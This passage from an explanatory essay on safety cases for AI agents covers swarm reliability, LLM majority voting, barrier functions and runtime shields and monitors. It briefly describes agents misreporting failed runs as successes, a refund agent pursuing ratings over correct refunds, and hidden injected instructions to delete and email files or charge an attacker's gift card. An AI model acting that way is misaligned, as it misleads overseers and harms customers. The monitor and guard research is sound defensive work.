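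The experiment supports free choice less strongly than it first appears to. Before the final check, the researchers froze each set of rules by putting the actions in a fixed order and allowing only the first permitted one. The 90% figure is for these frozen rules, which make the robot take the same action whenever it is in the same situation. Arya and colleagues showed that software can quickly check plans written by a language model, but the controllers that passed had predictable steps as well as good outcomes. A safety case would also usually need probabilities much higher than 0.7 or 0.8.

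### What the proof assumes

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its model of the world. If reversing a card charge works 60% of the time instead of the assumed 70%, five attempts give a slightly less than 99% chance of success. The calculation also assumes that an attempt is as likely to work after four failures as it was at the start. If the customer has closed the account, every attempt may fail.

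*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how much small errors in probabilities can matter, using a children's board game called First Orchard. The players roll a die to decide which fruit they pick, and they win if they pick all of it before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins 63% of the time. If the probability of each face can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best achievable chance of winning is between 43% and 80%, depending on the die. This small bias affects the result much more than the players' strategy does. The shop would have to estimate its probabilities from past payments, and those estimates could easily be off by more than 1/36.

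The proof also needs an exact statement of the goal. "The customer receives the refund" is true even if the agent also emailed the customer's bank details to someone else. The calculation can account for such a leak only if the engineers thought to include it in the model.

Finally, the high guarantee for the refund agent depended on its failures being recoverable. Retrying makes sense when a failed attempt changes nothing, but not when the attempt may have deleted the customer database. To prevent that kind of harm, engineers often use invariants or barrier functions to try to prove that the system can never enter the dangerous state.

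### Planners that search at random

Some robot motion planners are unpredictable by design. To move an arm around obstacles, a planner has to find a path through the possible combinations of joint angles, which are too numerous to try one by one. A popular method, the *rapidly exploring random tree*, starts from the arm's current position. It picks a random position, finds the nearest one already in the tree, and extends the tree a short way from there towards the random one. It discards the extension if the arm would hit something. It repeats this until the tree reaches the target. Two searches for the same target will usually produce different paths.

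Under suitable conditions, such a planner is *probabilistically complete*, which means that if there is a path with some room to spare on all sides, the probability that the planner has found a path approaches 1 as it takes more samples. This guarantee about the result doesn't depend on predicting the search. Engineers can also have software check the finished path for collisions before the arm moves, even if they couldn't predict how the planner would find it.

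But a guarantee about the limit doesn't specify how long the search will take. Suppose, to simplify, that the planner succeeds once a random sample lands in a gap that takes up a fraction q of the space. The probability that it has missed the gap after n samples is (1 − q)^n. If q is one in 100, 459 samples give a 99% chance of success. If the arm has six joints and each must be within a particular tenth of its range, q is one in a million and the planner needs about 4.6 million samples for the same chance. Real planners are more sophisticated, but narrow gaps slow them down for the same reason.

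If no path exists, a basic planner of this kind searches forever, and the operator can't tell whether it needs more time or will never finish. Completeness also doesn't help if the map is missing an obstacle. A safety case for the arm would need evidence of how often the planner succeeds within a fixed time and what the arm does when time runs out.

### Success at the wrong goal

The biggest weakness in the argument from competence is that we can expect a competent planner to achieve its own goal, which may not be the user's. The visitor in Yudkowsky's essay had to know that the friend wanted to get them to the airport. A better driver with a different destination in mind would have taken them there more reliably. If a shop's refund agent has learned to pursue five-star ratings, greater skill will bring more five-star ratings, whether or not the refunds are correct. Such an agent may also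 fail in the same way in every run.

Yudkowsky has also drawn pessimistic conclusions from unpredictability. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in some domain when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A novice can't imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over. An agent that can send emails, move money and run programs has many more options. People who expect a good result from it have to trust that it won't use a harmful strategy that none of them has thought of.

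*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a short proof that people can't accurately predict every decision of a system smarter than any person. The proof extends the argument about Deep Blue to every kind of decision. Anyone who could accurately predict them all would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still be able to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty. But there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and Yampolskiy thinks the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of their side effects. The paper concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, although people can make it safer.

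At most, the proof rules out predicting every decision, not predicting a particular one, such as whether a refund agent will ask for an email address. The number of unsafe paths also matters less than it seems, because a planner doesn't pick its path at random. Most conceivable routes to the airport cross somebody's garden, but the friend stays on the road because they care about more than arriving on time. The danger therefore depends on how much of what people care about is part of the agent's goal. Safety cases also don't promise complete safety. Even the demanding target Buhl and colleagues sketched for mass-casualty events allowed a tiny yearly chance of one.

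Drexler (2019) is more optimistic. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, rather than as a single mind with its own aims. On this view, strongly optimising a system for a bounded task can constrain what it does. People can also control a system whose workings they don't understand, partly by restricting its information and resources. Drexler thinks even superintelligent systems could safely provide planning services.

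The refund agent fits this description fairly well, because the shop can define a correct refund and decide which tools the agent gets. An agent told to increase next year's profits fits it badly, because the better it is at planning, the more ways it will find to raise profits, including some the shop would have forbidden if anyone had thought of them.

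## Reliable wholes from unreliable parts in robot swarms and language models

A skilled planner can be trusted because it is good at reaching its goal. A robot swarm may be trustworthy even if none of its robots is skilled or dependable. Each robot follows a few simple rules, senses only what is nearby and may break down, but the group can still get where it needs to go. Some AI developers want to do something similar with language models by combining many error-prone answers into one that is almost always right. Both approaches seem to support judging a system by its outcomes, since no single part has to be predictable.

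### How a swarm moves without a plan

Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* describes ten small wheeled robots that travel together to an infrared beacon, although none of them can tell where it is. Each robot has a sensor that detects only whether the beacon's light reaches it, and the robots in front shade those at the back. A robot turns away from any neighbour that comes too close. If it hasn't done so for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the group. Robots in the light keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shade.

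This small difference between light and shade makes the group drift towards the beacon. Engineers call such behaviour *emergent* because it isn't written into any robot's program and arises only when the robots interact. In the experiments, it took at least five robots. An observer would struggle to predict any one robot's path, but could reasonably expect the group to reach the beacon.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that the international safety standards for industrial and service robots deal with each robot individually and don't cover hazards that emerge at the level of the swarm. For example, ten robots might each stop correctly for an obstacle but together block the route to a fire exit.

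### A safety case for a robot cloakroom

AERoS is a process for building a safety case for emergent behaviour. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from a method for machine-learning components and illustrate it with a swarm that stores and fetches coats at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages:

1. Developers identify the hazards, such as a blocked passage, and decide what the swarm as a whole must do to be safe.
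2. They turn this into measurable requirements and check these through expert review and simulation.
3. They settle what information the robots will have, and which environments and faults the tests must include.
4. They design rules for the individual robots and adjust them until the group behaves as intended.
5. They verify the group's behaviour against the requirements, using simulations, physical tests or mathematical models.
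6. They install the software on real robots, record where reality differs from the tests, and test again with a way to shut down the whole swarm.

Each stage contributes an argument to the safety case, and developers go back to an earlier stage when they find a problem.

Many of the cloakroom requirements set limits for the swarm as a whole. In a day without faults, the swarm must have fewer than one collision at more than 0.5 metres per second. If 10% of the robots lose all communication, such collisions must rise by less than 0.1%. The share of robots standing still away from the delivery site must always be below 10%. These requirements are claims about outcomes rather than steps, because none of them depends on which robot does what.

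Other requirements apply to every robot all the time. A robot must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of a guest, and below 0.5 metres per second within two metres of a trained worker. A robot that speeds past a child violates the requirement even if the swarm as a whole has a good collision record. Abeywickrama and colleagues also suggest capping each robot's speed to meet the collision limit. So even a process designed for emergent behaviour relies partly on constraining individual robots.

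Some of the thresholds look more exact than anyone could verify. If the swarm normally has just under one serious collision a day, a rise of 0.1% means about one more in 1,000 days. Distinguishing that from chance would take millions of days of operation. The evidence so far is also limited. The researchers tested the requirements in a simulation of a four-by-four-metre laboratory, which is very different from an event with 10,000 guests. They have not yet published a worked example of the whole process.

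### Why a bigger swarm can be less reliable

People often assume that swarms are reliable because they contain so many spare robots. If each of N robots fails independently with probability p, and one survivor is enough to do the job, the swarm succeeds with probability 1 − p^N, which quickly approaches certainty as N grows. Bjerknes and Winfield reject this formula for robots that have to work together. Their swarm needs at least five working robots, so they calculate the probability that at least k out of N still work after time t:

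R = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) · w^i · (1 − w)^(N − i), with w = e^(−t/T).

Here w is the chance that one robot still works, T is the average time before a robot fails, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. An earlier study of 13 robots from three manufacturers found that T was about eight hours. For a swarm of ten robots that needs at least five working, the formula gives a reliability of 99.5% after 100 minutes, 92% after 200 and 71% after 300.

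Even this is too optimistic, because it treats a failed robot as if it had disappeared. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) had already examined how a robot in a similar swarm could fail. If a robot's radio breaks, it wanders off and the others carry on. A robot whose motors break while its electronics keep working is much more harmful, because it still communicates with the group and can anchor the whole swarm in place.

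Bjerknes and Winfield tested this by making robots fail on purpose, with ten runs for each kind of failure. If a failed robot had no effect on the others, the swarm would need an average of 328 seconds to leave it behind. With one completely dead robot it took 387 seconds, and with two it took 453. One robot whose motors had failed but which kept signalling raised the average to 879 seconds. With two such robots, the swarm broke down in four of the ten runs and needed an average of 1,279 seconds in the other six, sometimes leaving up to three healthy robots behind.

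The researchers then worked out what this means for larger swarms. The diameter of a swarm grows in proportion to √N, while its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to escape a failed robot, so the time this takes is proportional to √N ÷ (1/√N), which is N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, which suggests 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm. Larger swarms therefore take longer to recover and also have more robots that can fail in the meantime. Based on their trials, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm recovers if at least 90% of its robots keep working during that time. Their formula then gives these results:

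| Robots | Time to escape a failed robot | Reliability if T is 8 hours | Reliability if T is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 97% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 89% | 99.3% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 51% | 98% |
| 100 | 147 minutes | below 0.1% | 63% |

The exact figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from measurements on ten robots to much larger groups, the 90% limit is a cautious guess, and the calculation treats every failure as the worst kind. The calculation also doesn't apply to robots that can each finish the job alone. But one counterexample refutes the idea that swarms become more reliable simply by growing. The model may also overestimate the reliability of large swarms, because it uses the same failure rate for every robot. In practice, larger swarms often consist of smaller robots that break more easily. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) includes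 this effect in its simulations.

### Dealing with faulty robots

Switching off every robot that shows a fault can create obstacles for the rest of the swarm, although a dead robot does less harm than a half-working one. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, tested this approach in simulations of robots that carry items to a base while their motors and sensors gradually wear out. Working robots spent longer near the ones that had shut down while finding a way round them, which made them more likely to fail in the same place and enlarge the obstacle. In an arena with narrow corridors, dead robots could block the way completely.

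O'Keeffe's alternative was to detect wear early enough for the robot to drive back to the base for maintenance. In ten of eleven comparisons using the same fault detector, swarms that did this collected at least 64% more items than swarms that shut robots down. Most of that advantage disappeared in comparison with swarms that shut robots down at the ideal moment, because the detector had been raising the alarm too early for shutdowns to work well. Early maintenance still lets the operator get the robot back.

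Faults that come and go are harder to handle. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, simulated 200 robots that had to hold a formation behind a moving leader while faults randomly corrupted the positions they sent one another. At a fault rate of 10% per second, almost every robot had drifted far out of place within 25 seconds. The researchers then added backup communication paths, so that each robot could compare information from different paths and temporarily avoid a faulty one, and nearly all the robots held the formation. But when the fault rate rose to 35% for 20 seconds, about half of them dropped out.

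This protection works only if the leader never fails and at least one path is free of faults. Rare faults were also the hardest to detect. In tests with 20 robots, the method caught about 22% of the faults when a single neighbour was wrong 1% of the time, but about 90% when that neighbour was wrong half the time.

Newer designs also include fault detection in each robot. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), every drone monitors its own health, tells the others when its performance has degraded, and makes an emergency landing if it can't fly back. The swarm removes a drone from its list when the drone stops sending signals. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) covers trials in which some robots fail during the task and the rest have to take over, but presents them as representative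 tests, not as a guarantee for the worst case. Swarm engineers increasingly treat redundancy as something they have to manage, not as an automatic benefit of large numbers.

### A million moves without a mistake

Language models have an advantage over robots here, because a bad answer doesn't obstruct the others. Software can ask a model the same question several times, compare the answers and discard the unwanted ones before anything happens in the world. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with a system called MAKER, which they tested on the Towers of Hanoi.

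In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right will probably make a mistake within the first 100, so on its own it has practically no chance of finishing.

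MAKER divides the puzzle into single moves and calls the model separately for each one. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and has to reply with the next move and the resulting position. The software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format. It counts the remaining replies as votes and keeps calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

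Suppose each vote is independent and correct with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer ends up k ahead, and swap every correct vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The swapped sequence puts the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. Since the same holds for every such pair of sequences, the correct answer wins with probability

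1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

To get the chance of solving the whole puzzle, one raises this to the power of the number of moves. If the model is right 99% of the time, the results are as follows:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

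Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. But the method depends on small steps. If each reply had to cover 100 moves, most replies would contain a mistake, and the software would need far more replies before any answer gained the required lead.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even then. It made on the order of one mistake in 1,000 moves, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with k = 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

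Most moves needed only the minimum of three votes, but move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. With an error rate of one in 1,000, such a close vote would practically never happen, even in a million moves, so the model's error rate on that move must have been far higher. In the two wrong answers that the researchers show, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and made the same illegal move, but wrote down the new position differently. MAKER treats answers as the same only if they match exactly, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates, which made it easier for the correct answer to win.

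Discarding bad replies also helped prevent shared mistakes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, because a confused model tended to repeat the same reasoning. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the software kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when the software discarded both.

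### What MAKER and swarms have in common

In both cases, success depends on errors being either independent or easy to detect. A malformed reply is like a dead robot because the system can recognise it and carry on without it. A neatly formatted wrong answer is more like the robot with broken motors and working signals, because it still influences the group. Winfield and Nembrini made a related distinction between random component faults and design mistakes. Spare robots help with random faults, but not with a faulty program that every robot runs.

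MAKER's success is weaker evidence than it seems that a system can be reliable while choosing its own steps. The researchers supplied the strategy to test whether models can carry out instructions, not whether they can work out what to do. This strategy allows exactly one correct move in each position, so anyone who knows it can list all 1,048,575 moves in advance. Only the text the model writes before each move is unpredictable. MAKER achieves a reliable outcome by controlling every step, whereas a robot in a swarm can move in many acceptable ways.

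A shop could use voting to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund, as long as the software pays only after the vote. Most of the refund agent's other steps, such as wording a message or choosing what to check first, have no single correct answer, so two good answers might split the vote unless the software can detect that they are equivalent.

### When the majority is wrong

By the same voting formula, if the model is more likely than not to give one particular wrong answer, further votes make that answer more likely to win. Suppose an ambiguous sentence in the shop's policy leads the model to approve a forbidden refund in 60% of replies. Voting with k = 3 raises the error rate to 77%, and k = 10 raises it to 98%, so the agent becomes more consistent but makes the wrong decision more often.

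The correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers and no wrong answer is more common than the correct one. But a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the correct answer will win on every question, because the model may always get some questions wrong. Voting removes nearly all of a model's occasional errors but none of these consistent ones, and an assessor can't tell from the average which kind an agent makes.

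*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites earlier work in which a vote over a model's repeated answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points without further training. Because a calculation can go wrong in many ways, right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do.

Models also tend to give the same wrong answers on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

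The mathematics of correlation shows why adding voters doesn't solve this. If N voters are each correct with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the share of correct votes is

p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), this variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however large N becomes. With a correlation ρ of 0.25, for example, 20 voters reduce the variance only as much as 3.5 independent voters would, and even a million reduce it no more than four independent voters would.

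A model in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) implies a similar limit on the error rate itself. Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time, and a common factor, such as how misleading a question is, accounts for half of what makes each voter right or wrong. Even with an unlimited number of voters, the majority will be wrong on 3.5% of yes-or-no questions. If the voters were independent, it would be wrong on practically none.

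Using different models helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes overlap more between models that share a developer or an architecture. They also overlap more between accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their diversity produced fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The gains were often small, such as 0.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

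The largest gain, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, was 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100. But the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer and got 1.2 fewer right. This could be a good trade for a shop, because the software can pass a refund case to an employee when the models disagree.

### Beyond the puzzle

MAKER's approach can extend to ordinary work only if the work divides into small steps that a model usually gets right. Meyerson and colleagues began to test this with a version that also uses voting to decide how to divide the task. It solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in their test and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But multiplication, like the Towers of Hanoi, has one right answer, and the researchers leave open which important problems can't easily be divided this way. They also think small steps have a safety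 benefit, because a model that is given only a tiny part of a task is easier to restrict and audit.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives a more general theory, based on the mathematics of error-correcting codes. It treats a task as a set of connected claims. Some agents each judge one claim, and others each check whether a small group of claims is consistent. Any agent may fail to answer, and messages between agents may get lost.

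The introductory example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an arithmetic mistake in the third step. The agents judging steps 1 and 2 approve them, but those judging steps 3 and 4 give no answer. One group check covers steps 1 and 4 and passes, so step 4 must be sound. Another covers steps 1 to 3 and fails. Since steps 1 and 2 are sound, the mistake must be in step 3. A further check, on steps 2 to 4, times out, but the team no longer needs it. If the agent judging step 2 had also given no answer, the team could not have told from the failed check whether the mistake was in step 2 or step 3.

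Both the type of failure and the arrangement of the checks matter to designers. In one calculation, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik kept the combined rate of failed checks and lost messages at 10% and varied the mix. The share of claims left unresolved was 15% when all the failures were checks without a verdict and 33% when they were all lost messages. When the checks overlapped so closely that information often went round in short loops, up to 4.7 times as many claims stayed unresolved as the theory predicts for a network without such loops.

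All of this assumes that an agent either gives a correct answer or gives none. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confident mistakes or correlated failures. They also state that MAKER resembles their networks only in structure, because it relies on repeated random samples. They recommend checking a sample of an agent's answers and applying the theory only if wrong answers are negligibly rare. Many current agents would fail that check. Most of the failed runs that Li and colleagues recorded ended as if they had succeeded, so another agent reading the runs' reports would have had no reason to discard them.

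## The case for limiting the states an agent can reach

A shop can rule out some mistakes without predicting its agent's steps or measuring how often the agent succeeds. If the payment software caps each refund at $100, even a confused or deceived agent can't issue a $150 refund. Two refunds of $75 would still go through, so the shop may also want to cap the total. People who favour this approach would base a safety case on *invariants*, conditions that must hold at every moment of a run, whichever steps the agent takes.

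### Staying inside a safe set

The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how controllers, such as thermostats, use feedback to steer a system. Engineers often want such a system to be *stable*. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defined a resting point as stable if a system that starts close enough to it always stays close to it. For a marble, the bottom of a bowl is stable because the marble stays nearby after a small push, but the top of an upturned bowl is not, because a small push makes the marble roll off.

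Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without calculating the marble's path. The proof needs a quantity that is lowest at the resting point and never increases over time, such as the marble's energy. A marble with little energy can't climb far up the side, whichever way it rolls.

A system is safe if it never enters a dangerous state, whether or not it returns to a particular point. A set of states is *forward invariant* if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it, and *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines safety this way. A dog in a well-fenced garden will stay in the garden, even though nobody can predict where it will run. Engineers can also combine the two ideas, as in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021), which uses one function to bring a system to its target and another to keep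 it safe on the way.

The function that keeps the system safe is a *barrier function*, h, which assigns a number to each state. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a system that moves in separate steps, as an agent does, the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − g) · h(current state),

where g is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each step may therefore use up at most the share g of the remaining margin. Applying the condition k times shows that h is still at least (1 − g)^k times its starting value, which can't be negative if the system started in the safe set. *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) gives a short proof along these lines. A smaller g keeps the system further from the edge. Every safe state must also offer at least one action that meets the condition, or the agent could run out of permitted moves.

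Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a budget of $1,000, and h is the money left. With g = 0.2, each refund may use at most a fifth of what remains. If the agent always pays the maximum, its refunds are $200, $160, $128 and so on, and it has $107 left after ten, or more if any refund is smaller. The total stays within $1,000 whatever order the requests arrive in, because the condition depends only on the money left.

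This margin prevents the agent from making some refunds that the budget would cover. If every customer wants $40 for a broken kettle, the agent can make only 21 refunds, because it then has $160 left and may pay out no more than $32 at a time. With g = 1, it could make all 25, but it could also lose the whole $1,000 in a single mistake.

The proof covers only h. A $40 refund to the wrong person reduces the budget by as much as a $40 refund to the right one, so it meets the condition. To prevent it, the shop needs another rule, such as allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order.

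### Switching to a trusted fallback

*Runtime assurance* means checking a system while it runs and switching to a trusted fallback before it crosses a limit. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An advanced controller that nobody fully trusts normally runs the system, while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by. A switch monitors the system's state and transfers control to the simple controller if the system gets too close to a limit.

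The switch has to act while the fallback can still prevent an accident. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the switch checks the distance to an obstacle every half second, the car covers 10 metres between checks. The switch must therefore hand over to the fallback at 50 metres, even though the car is not yet in immediate danger.

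Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of this approach. Boeing developed a sophisticated flight controller for it and based a second on the simpler, well-understood control laws of the 747. Some F-16 fighters carry a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has no time left to react, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. Here the untrusted controller is the human pilot, whose actions the system doesn't need to predict.

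Researchers apply the same idea to learning agents with a *shield*, software that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The agent can then learn by trial and error without making the worst errors. Some shields give no guarantee, because they depend on a learned estimate of the danger. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that compares the agent's remaining safety budget with a learned forecast of future costs. The paper presents the result only as a warning signal.

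*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a shield with a stronger guarantee. The shield tracks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has received confirmation. Software uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how each tool call changes these facts, then calculates the highest probability of harm that any sequence of permitted calls could produce. This is like the worst-case calculation for refunds, except that it uses the worst probabilities consistent with the logs. The software removes calls from the permitted set until the probability of harm falls below a chosen limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model behind the shield, so a company can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

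Baheri and Wei tested the shield in a simulated file system, using logs from an agent that had never done anything dangerous. A simpler shield that took these logs at face value certified the risk as zero, although a hostile agent could cause harm every time. The new shield treated anything missing from the logs as uncertain and blocked it if it could lead to harm, but still forbade only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action.

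The researchers then ran seven agents, six of them based on small language models, 150 times each. About a quarter of the runs contained a hidden instruction to delete files and email them to someone. Up to 85% of an agent's runs ended in harm without the shield, compared with none of the 1,050 runs with it. One model's success rate also rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after the shield blocked a forbidden call, the model went back and got the confirmation it had skipped.

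### Trusting the guard instead of the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a general argument for designs like these. Engineers of the most critical conventional systems aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish that rate, so they also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. Engineers who can't show that a component is free of faults therefore have to build a system that tolerates its faults.

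Bloomfield and Rushby therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards. A guard may itself use some AI, for instance to recognise other cars, but then a simpler or differently built system should guard it. The chain ends with conventional software that engineers can verify. Engineers have long used similar methods to put commercial software of uncertain quality into critical systems.

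They contrast this "dependability perspective" with a "trustworthiness perspective", in which assurance for the AI component itself comes from careful training and testing. They accept that many systems need both, because a guard that can't detect pedestrians can't keep a car away from them. The refund desk is easier to protect, since a guard can read the amount and card number directly from a database.

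Their argument is persuasive for failures that a guard can recognise. But they point out that many of the worst accidents, such as Chernobyl, involved unexpected interactions between components. A shop with a correct payment limit and a correct identity check could still lose money if a fault elsewhere copied the wrong card number into the customer's account.

### Three layers with probabilities

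*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts layered protection to language-model agents. Each layer has an *assume-guarantee contract*, under which it guarantees a property with a given probability if an assumption holds. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer compares the robot's plan with the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the camera on. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are within the operating domain and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into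 the corridor, and a barrier function limits the force of the robot's arm.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the combined probability with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers. In the worst case, the failures never coincide, so the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23% and the whole system is safe at least 77% of the time. If engineers also know how often each layer succeeds when the layers before it have succeeded, they can multiply:

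P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both).

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, this gives 85.7%. The paper also includes a higher figure, which adds the chances that two layers fail together. This figure is labelled a lower bound but is an upper bound, so a safety case can't rely on it.

Each of these layers checks something different, so they don't back each other up. If the operational layer's rate falls to 75%, the worst-case figure falls to 62%, and raising the other two layers' rates to 99% brings it back only to 73%.

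Nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities properly for a language-model agent. Each step depends on earlier ones, which breaks the usual statistical assumption of independent samples. If the same model works in several layers, one weakness may affect them all. The estimates may also become outdated as conditions change, and engineers have to redo them when they replace the model. The contracts also don't cover messages from other agents, which could mislead an agent without containing an openly malicious instruction.

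Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary because the relevant information becomes available at three different times: the rules before the run, the state of the world only when the robot observes it, and the movement only while it happens. This is a good reason to check at all three times, but their claim doesn't require three separate components, since they count a single component that checks at all three times as three hidden layers. A refund agent has no body to move, so it may also have little use for the functional layer.

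### Results from tools that enforce rules

Several groups have measured what happens when software checks an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the booking software carries out many well-formed requests that the airline's policy forbids. The researchers added four checks that read the database before the agent changes anything. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them.

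An audit found that the check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the check on baggage was right in only 2 of 42 cases. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends, among other measures, testing such checks on independently written scenarios.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan as well as its individual tool calls. A language model translates the company's policy into logical formulas, which people then correct. The agent writes a plan, and a program verifier checks every path through it before any tool runs. Because the agent may depart from the plan, a monitor also checks each call. In 207 tasks with four models, there were no policy violations with Soteria, while at least 7% of tasks had a violation with competing tools. In a separate test with two of the models, verified plans without the monitor still led to 12 and 22 violations in 50 airline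 tasks, so the guarantee comes from the monitor.

A monitor can block a forbidden step, but it can't make the agent take a necessary one, such as reading a file back after changing it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that runtime monitors give guarantees only for one step or a short series of steps. Soteria can instead check in advance that every successful path through the plan includes the required step.

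In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their guard's rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that the guard's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. In one example, a hidden instruction tells a retail agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the charge and the card isn't on the account. Across five models, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, while agents with LeanGuard made none.

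These zeros show only that no agent broke the rules as written, because both groups used the same rules to block calls and to count violations. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each run complied with the full policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the guard and 6.5% with the guard and an explanation of each refusal. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the formal rules left out.

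Enforcement had very different effects on how often agents completed their tasks:

| Tool | Test | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed checks | Airline, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Four fixed checks | Airline, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Soteria | Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria | File and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 18.6% |
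| LeanGuard | Airline, retail and telecom, five Qwen models | 72.7% | 70.9% |
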